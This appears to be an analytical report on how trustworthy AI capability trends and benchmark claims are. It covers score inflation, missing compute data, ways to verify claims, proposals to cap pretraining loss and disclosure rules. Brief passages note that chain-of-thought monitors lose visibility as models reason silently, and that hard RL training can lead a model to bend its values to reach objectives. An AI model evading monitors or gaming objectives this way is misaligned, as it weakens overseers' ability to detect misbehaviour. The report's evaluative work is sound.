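Inflated and missing results are very unlikely to have created the rise in AI capability since 2023, which is much larger than the usual gap between developers' scores and independent ones. But they could easily make a single year's progress look 20% or 25% too fast, and they make it hard to tell what is causing the progress.

### Wrong levels and wrong slopes

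A trend has a level, which is how capable models are at a given time, and a slope, which is how fast they are improving. An error that stays the same over time affects only the level:

measured slope = true slope + yearly change in the error

The figures in this table are invented. In every row, a company's best model really gains 15 points in a year.

| Error in the scores | Start of year | End of year | Measured gain |
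|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 145 | 15 |
| Always 3 points too high | 133 | 148 | 15 |
| Grows from 0 to 3 points | 130 | 148 | 18 (20% too fast) |
| Shrinks from 3 points to 0 | 133 | 145 | 12 (20% too slow) |

A developer's exaggeration distorts its own trend only if the amount changes. If the developer exaggerates less over time, its progress looks slower than it is. A one-time change distorts the trend less over a longer period. Suppose a developer's true gain is 15 points a year, and its exaggeration grows by three points once and then stays there. Its progress looks 20% too fast over one year (3 / 15), but only 5% too fast over four years (3 / 60).

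Changes in release delays can distort the slope even if every score is correct. Suppose a company releases one model in January, six months after finishing it, and another the following January, three months after finishing it. The public sees 15 months of internal progress in 12 months, so the public trend looks 25% faster than the internal one. This effect is temporary, because a company that starts with a six-month delay can gain at most six months by removing it.

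A constant error in test scores can also distort the slope of a trend when researchers convert the scores into a measure of capability. Suppose a developer always overstates its results on the ARC-AGI puzzles by five percentage points, and its models' true scores rise from 50% to 90%. The ECI formula converts that rise into a gain of 10.5 ECI points. The published scores rise from 55% to 95%, which the formula converts into a gain of 13.1 points, 25% more, because each percentage point counts for more near the top of the scale. In the real index, results from other tests would reduce the error.

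### When the compute figures are missing

Our World in Data counts 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, and about half of them have no compute figure. Epoch AI's staff said in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

An invented example shows how this can affect a fit of capability against compute. Suppose ten times the compute always adds 10 points, and newer methods add another 10 points at any level of compute.

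| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Old, small | 10²⁴ | 110 |
| Old, large | 10²⁵ | 120 |
| New, small | 10²⁴ | 120 |
| New, large | 10²⁶ | 140 |

A straight line fitted to all four models rises 11.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is slightly too high, because the model with the largest compute budget also used the newest methods. If the developer of the large new model keeps its compute secret, the line through the other three rises only 5 points. If the small new model is missing instead, the line rises 15. The estimated effect of compute can therefore be half its true size or one and a half times its true size, depending on which model is missing.

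The real data resemble the case that gives 5 points, because compute figures are often available for small new models with downloadable weights but often missing for leading closed models. This could make compute look less important than it is. Better methods arriving along with larger budgets would make it look more important than it is, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger. Denain's estimate of how much GPQA Diamond scores rise with compute could therefore be too high or too low.

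The seven highest compute estimates in the database are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None are for Anthropic's models, although these are among the most capable. Anthropic's training runs may be smaller, as Sam McCandlish's statement about the company's 2026 models suggests, or Epoch AI may lack estimates for the largest ones. Either way, a trend fitted to the largest known runs would leave out a developer that may get unusually good results from its compute.

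Random errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten the line. If the base-10 logarithm of true compute has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 (about a factor of three), the fitted slope will be around 80% of the true one, because 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8.

### Who supplies the scores in ECI?

Trends over time avoid this problem, because ECI does not use compute. But it needs test scores, some of which come from developers. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the index, which covers 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for 14.

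Nearly all of those 14 are old tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, which Epoch AI added to cover a wider range of difficulty. They mainly help place models from 2023 and 2024, because the newest models would score close to the maximum. If developers exaggerated these results, the early part of the ECI trend would be too high, and later progress would look slower than it was.

Outside leaderboards are not always independent of developers. The list includes GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI created. Epoch AI also says it relies on the leaderboards' maintainers to check submitted results.

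The index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings and providers, which creates a small upward bias of the kind that private testing caused on LMArena. If newer models have more settings to choose from, this bias will grow over time and make the slope slightly too steep.

### Developers' scores against independent ones

Epoch AI compared eight companies' models on GPQA Diamond and found no significant difference between the published scores and its own. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and got 84.5% in Epoch AI's tests. For the seven models whose developers had reported a score, the published scores were 1.1 percentage points higher on average than Epoch AI's. The published score for the eighth model, Mistral's, came from a third party.

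This test could easily have missed a modest exaggeration. Epoch AI's results had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so only a gap of about 4 points or more could count as significant for any one model. The comparison also used only one model from each company. It left out an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a published score of 65% but averaged 55% over Epoch AI's 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to test settings, though it could not identify which ones.

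SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a broader comparison by the research fellow Sam Donahue, found a larger gap. Across 194 matched pairs of developer and independent scores on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

The larger sample makes this the better estimate of the overall gap, but it also has problems. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across sources, and that an audit found 27 methodological issues. It also calls an example with a gap of 0.2 points typical of the mean, which makes little sense if the mean is 5.0. A few very large gaps could have raised the average, since the distribution is skewed toward large gaps.

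Programming tests may have some of the largest gaps between developers' own results and independent ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports a best developer-run score of 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and a best score of about 59–61% in independent tests by the company Scale. The two scores may come from different models or harnesses, so the difference of about 20 points is not a measure of exaggeration.

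The gap steepens the slope only if it has widened over time. A single average cannot show whether it has, but it can help set a rough limit. Even if the whole five-point gap had opened within one year on the ARC-AGI puzzles, it would have added only about 6% to a normal year's gain of 15 ECI points for a model near the middle of the scale, or about 24% for one near the top.

### Choosing what to report

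Developers can also leave out tests on which a model did badly, and they have many tests to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases from six companies between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 26 public programming benchmarks among their reported results.

An index such as ECI can still compare models when scores are missing for reasons unrelated to the results, because other tests link the models. It becomes biased if developers leave out the worst scores. In an invented example, a model's results on different tests vary around its true ability with a standard deviation of 3 index points. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the best five would overstate the model's ability by about 2.2 points. If it runs 26 tests and still publishes only the best five, the overstatement rises to about 4.1 points. Having more tests available could therefore make progress look faster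 even if developers' reporting habits stayed the same.

A developer may drop an old test for legitimate reasons, such as all the leading models doing well on it or the test having known faults. But when a company publishes only a list of results, it is hard to tell whether it left out a test for one of these reasons or because its model's score was embarrassing.

Differences in reporting habits can also mean that a chart that seems to show the industry's progress mostly shows one company's. *Vibe Coding* notes that most of the release-day scores in its SWE-bench Verified series belong to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic publishes such a score with each release and other companies mostly do not.

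Models with downloadable weights are easier to check, but their developers often don't supply independent results either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models. Only eight included any third-party evaluation, and 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. If a developer tests its new model with a better harness and copies a rival's old score, part of the apparent progress comes from the harness.

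### What happens when models outgrow a test

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a test as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. A test starts to lose this ability well before models reach 100%. *Vibe Coding* reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (95.0% against 88.6%) and by 10.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro (80.0% against 69.2%). These are developer-run results, but they show how a test can compress differences near the top of its scale.

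The size of this effect follows from the ECI formula. For a score p, a small error in the score becomes an error in capability of:

error in capability ≈ error in score / (slope × p(1 − p))

*A benchmark is a sensor* applies this to FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set. A score of 50% puts a model's ECI at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times larger at 95% because p(1 − p), where p is the score, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

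The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, although they usually vary less near the top. If the noise were proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, as it is for simple random sampling, the uncertainty at a score of 95% would be about 1.7 points. That is still more than a month of progress at 15 points a year, so a chart based on a nearly saturated test might not show a brief change in the rate of progress.

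### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion that capability is rising depends least on data that outsiders cannot verify. In scores Epoch AI published before 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) had an ECI of 125.8 (interval 114.6 to 132.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) had 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4), which leaves a gap of 19 points between the intervals. Among models that anyone can download and test, the gap between the intervals for LLaMA-65B (2023) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) is 22 points. A bias would have to be very large, and favour only the newer models, to produce such differences. The ranking also depends little on the exact shape of the curve that converts scores into capability.

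How fast capability is rising is less certain. The average rate over those 32 months could be anywhere from 7 to 16 points a year if GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro were at opposite ends of their intervals. That range overstates the uncertainty, because such a combination is unlikely and many other models help determine the trend.

A recent change of pace is much harder to establish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If the pace really doubled in one period out of five and the method caught 90% of these cases, more than 60% of the accelerations it reported would still be false. The paper recommends treating such results only as a reason to investigate further.

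Agreement between indices is less reassuring than it seems, because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in ECI. Outsiders can be fairly confident of the average pace over several years, but any claim about the past six months could have large errors, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

Explanations for the rise depend most on data that outsiders cannot check. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* needed several models with known compute and the same training recipe. It found only three suitable families, all Meta's Llama models. Its central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, but the estimates ranged from no fall to fiftyfold. Attributing the rise to RL, hiring or AI assistance requires even more information about how a company works, and readers have only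 a redacted version of METR's evidence on Anthropic.

### What forecasters do about it

Forecasters have tried to rely less on any one measure. The AI Futures Project had used METR's time horizon to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI that useful would have. They added two measures: how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and how much revenue those companies earn. Revenue has the advantage that auditors and investors examine it, but it can also rise because of wider use or better marketing.

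Three months later, the group changed its forecasts a great deal because of evidence that the public could not fully check. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, named METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest single source. They took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Cotra also based a forecast on METR's assessment without seeing the unredacted version.

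Lifland and colleagues compared several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on figures companies supplied. One extrapolates from a chart Anthropic published showing how much of its research AI had automated. Another extrapolates from reports of how much AI increases researchers' output, which the forecasters warn may be too optimistic.

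Distrusting company figures can make a forecast earlier. One of the group's methods relates AI's help with research to ECI, and gives December 2027 if the self-reported figures are accurate. If AI had given no meaningful help a year earlier, the same method gives July 2027, because a lower starting point with the same level today makes the trend steeper.

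## What would make capability claims checkable?

Developers could make most capability claims checkable with methods that already exist and cost little compared with training a model. No single method is enough, because a score can be misleading due to the questions, the test conditions, the model version or the choice of which results to publish. Nearly every check needs the developer's cooperation. The rules in force in December 2026 require some cooperation on safety, but hardly any on the accuracy of scores.

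### Test questions that developers never hold

An independent body can write questions, keep them secret and run every new model on them. This guards against contamination, but the protection weakens with each test because the questions pass through the developer's servers.

Writing the questions is therefore the main expense. Suppose specialists charge $1,000 to write and check each one. A 500-question test would then cost $500,000, or $100,000 per model if the body retires it after testing five models. Running a model on the questions might cost about $1,200, based on the $116 it cost to run GPT-6 Astra on 50 physics problems.

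Someone has to pay for secret test sets, and FrontierMath shows the risk of letting a developer do it, because OpenAI commissioned its problems and got to see some of them. Publishing each set after retiring it would let others find mistakes they couldn't see while it was secret, and correct old scores.

### Reruns before release, and full logs

When outsiders rerun a test before a model's release, they can check whether the score holds up under their own conditions before the company's figure spreads. ARC Prize ran a good test of o3 in December 2024, but OpenAI later released a different model, so the result did not describe the product. Evaluators often have little time. METR wrote that it tested o3 before release for a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. The company also decides whom to invite, so an evaluator who publishes unwelcome results may not get early access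 again.

Developers could publish their test harness, token budget, number of runs and every answer at almost no cost. A log of 500 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 20 megabytes. Outsiders could then regrade a sample without access to the model. If a company had wrongly marked 25 of the 500 answers as correct, its score would be five percentage points too high, and someone who regraded 60 randomly chosen answers would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the errors.

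A developer could still pass this check by publishing only the log of its best run out of five. To prevent that, it would have to register its test plan in advance and publish every run. Full logs also expose the test questions and the model's reasoning, so only an auditor could see the logs of secret tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Only people inside a company can find out how many runs it discarded, what its training data contained and how much compute it used. Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who get access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the evaluators will come from several organisations and monitor the company's key measurements as well as its safety practices. OpenAI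 is also preparing a pilot of embedded evaluations, according to a notice published with Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. Two such assessments a year at each of six companies would take a little over six person-years, which is trivial for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be harder to find enough people who understand the work and have no ties to the companies.

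Redaction is the obvious weakness, as METR's experience showed. Evaluators could partly avoid it if they had the right to publish verdicts on specific public statements, since these verdicts would not reveal any methods. For example, an evaluator could say that a score is accurate but comes from a setup customers cannot buy. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know exactly which claim it had checked.

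### Proof that a stated model produced a stated score

Meta's highest Llama 4 rating came from a different model than the one people could download. A cryptographic commitment makes such a substitution easy to catch. Before a test, the developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string. Anyone who later has the file can check that it is the same one by hashing it again.

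Outsiders never get a closed model's weights, but attested hardware offers a way to check its test results without them. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, which uses it to sign a statement of which weights, harness and questions it loaded and what the model output. Nvidia has supported this since the H100, and the model runs at close to its normal speed.

However, the developer usually owns the machine that signs the score and could tamper with it. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000, and the keys could also be used to undermine Nvidia's attestation. A signed score is therefore much more convincing when it comes from a data centre the developer does not control.

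A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that the committed weights produced a given output, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip. In 2024 Sun and colleagues generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proofs for 500 answers would take up to 125 hours. If the time grew in proportion to model size and answer length, 500 answers that were five times longer, from a model 100 times larger, would need up to 62,500 hours of computing. A leading developer could afford this, provided the method works at that size.

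Even a perfect proof would leave contamination untouched. A model that has memorised the answers really does produce the score.

### Pachocki's common limits

Benchmarks test only the abilities somebody has thought to test. This is partly why Pachocki wants developers to compare pretraining loss, since better prediction may bring abilities nobody has looked for yet. OpenAI's November post also proposes a policy, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit.

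Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Two months earlier, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. By the time anyone first uses models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, Pachocki wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate them.

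Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. A loss limit of 0.70 per token could therefore stop Anthropic but let OpenAI continue, even if the two companies' models predicted text equally well. Several OpenAI employees replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was easy.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki had already named: losses are hard to compare between companies, are far removed from tests that people can act on, and ignore progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover considered a simple version of the proposal, in which no company trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and judged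 it worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full. First, loss misses the large gains from reinforcement learning (RL). Second, a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into RL, which may be more dangerous.

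The second drawback is that a developer can raise a model's average loss while leaving it hardly any less useful. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a developer trains its model to assign almost no probability to a symbol that makes up one token in a thousand, so that its loss on that symbol is 50 instead of 1. The average loss rises by about 0.05, as much as OpenAI's fell in four months at its 2026 pace.

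An evaluator who saw the loss on each token would notice this trick at once, and could cap each token's contribution. A developer might more subtly submit a version of the model from before the final lowering of the learning rate. The same kind of loss reading misled researchers in 2020. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

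A limit would also give companies near it a reason to make their progress look slow, whereas they now benefit from appearing to improve quickly. If losses levelled off just above an agreed limit, outsiders could mistake that for a failure of scaling.

Pachocki's own September essay supports the worry about RL. In it, he warns that a model trained hard enough on very difficult objectives can learn to bend its apparently good values to reach them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another problem that Anthropic raised, that companies could use a pause to find better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point in reply to Davidmanheim and prefers caps on compute, which would also restrict the experiments used to develop such methods.

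Kaplan would rather add other measures than drop loss, which he considers a far better measure of capability than total training compute. He says that companies can game ECI too, but would lose more by doing so. This makes sense, because to lower its ECI a company would have to make its model fail at useful tasks, or at least pretend to fail. Anthropic has separately begun publishing three measurements of its own operations: how much of its AI research is performed by AI, how well people and systems oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. These would reveal some progress that a loss limit misses, but they depend even more on the company's definitions, because it is much less clear what counts as AI "performing" a piece of research than what counts as a correct next token.

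### What a comparable loss measure would need

METR has asked for more disclosure of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, in a comment that thezvi quotes, hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI's post. Cotra and Denain also discuss what data beyond the 13 published losses would help interpret OpenAI's acceleration. To compare companies, researchers would need a common text that none of the companies has trained on, a common unit, and the training compute behind each model.

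The text would have to be fairly long. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, measuring the average to within about 0.002 takes four million tokens, roughly the length of 30 novels. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be higher. Even so, computing the loss is cheap. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, four million tokens take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16 H100-hours, which would cost around $30.

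Keeping the text secret is harder, because outsiders cannot measure the loss themselves. Companies seldom sell access to their base models and will not hand over the weights, so an evaluator would have to bring the text to an isolated machine inside the company and watch the test. After every company had been tested, the evaluator could publish the text so that others could check its quality, then collect new text for the next round.

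New text is never exactly as hard to predict as the old, so each round has to include an older model. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.240 per byte on the January text. On the July text, the same model has a loss of 0.251 and its successor 0.241. Comparing the older model's January result with the successor's July result would suggest that progress had stopped, while the two July results show an improvement of 0.010. Some of that improvement could come from newer knowledge, if the July text refers to events that only the successor has read about. Testing on private documents and code that do not depend on recent news would reduce this problem.

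No single kind of text is fair to models trained on different data, which is why Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores. Evaluators should therefore report separate losses for code, scientific writing, conversation and several languages. They should measure loss per byte and give every model the same length of preceding text, because models predict better with more context.

For the scaling hypothesis, the compute figure matters most, but it can be approximate. A company could round its pretraining compute to the nearest power of two, which would put the figure off by a factor of at most 1.41. With the 2020 scaling-law exponent of 0.05, that error changes the predicted loss by less than 2%, while a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 11%. The company should separately report the compute used for RL and for models that generated synthetic training data.

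A company could go further and publish the hash of its predicted loss before a large run. When it revealed the prediction afterwards, anyone could check that it had not changed the prediction to fit the result. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast was this kind of test, except that outsiders had to trust the company about when it made the prediction.

### What the rules require

Laws on advanced AI grew out of concern about dangerous models, so they concentrate on severe harm. They use training compute to decide which models they cover because they largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable AI. Caputo (2025) noted this assumption early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, just as companies were turning to other methods such as longer reasoning.

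| Rule | What developers must disclose or allow | Does it cover the accuracy of capability claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Documentation and risk evaluations for the EU's AI Office, usually including outside evaluators | Partly: information given to the regulator, mainly about severe risks |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Only statements about catastrophic risk and its management |
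| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not in the commitments announced so far |

Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on such a model, including evaluation results. They must use independent external evaluators unless an exception applies, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They must also record how much compute they used to train the model and give the AI Office that figure on request.

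Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests, which is the closest any of the three comes to a duty to report capability accurately. But companies report to the regulator, and the evaluations cover risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The public gets at most a summary, and nobody has to check the mathematics score in a launch announcement.

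SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and saying how far third parties took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This ban could cover a false claim that a model cannot help to build a weapon, but it would not cover an inflated programming score.

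The threshold may also miss capable models. It excludes inference compute, though it includes compute used for RL, which partly addresses Caputo's concern. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are below the threshold, so they may fall outside the law's definition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by the end of January. An audit of internal controls examines whether a company follows its own procedures. It could include how the company measures and reports benchmark scores, but only if the standards require it.

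Amodei's outline for future legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control over the general pace of development. None of these directly concerns advertised scores, but a legal speed limit would force governments to decide how to measure capability, because a company could otherwise comply by choosing an index that rises more slowly.

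### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one for a company that worries about reckless development. Publishing complete test logs can also reveal the questions, which makes them less useful to everyone else.

These reasons apply much more strongly to methods than to results. Rivals can learn about OpenAI's progress from a loss of 0.732, but little about its methods. Results are still somewhat useful to rivals, since a sudden fall in one company's loss suggests that pretraining deserves more investment. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent.

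A delay would further reduce how much disclosure helps rivals. If every company had to publish a model's loss and rounded compute six months after release, the model would usually have been superseded by the time rivals saw the figures. Outsiders would still have seen the first signs of OpenAI's February acceleration by about August, three months before the company published its chart.

Totals and averages, such as Anthropic's three measurements, are safer to publish than details but easier to present favourably, as the company did with "not yet by a factor of 2". An embedded evaluator could guard against this by confirming both the figure and the wording. For test questions, developers could give an auditor the complete logs immediately and publish them when the question set is retired.

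Companies may also overestimate the danger of disclosure. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspected in November that METR's unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's pretraining losses. If he was right, Anthropic withheld information in November and published some of it in December, after OpenAI had gone first. A common deadline would remove the disadvantage of going first.

SB 53 offers a model for handling information that has to stay secret longer. A company may redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could extend this rule to capability claims and set a date for publishing the full version. By late 2028, Anthropic's evidence about its research in October 2026 will probably be of little use to rivals, but outsiders could still use it to check whether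 METR had good grounds for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.
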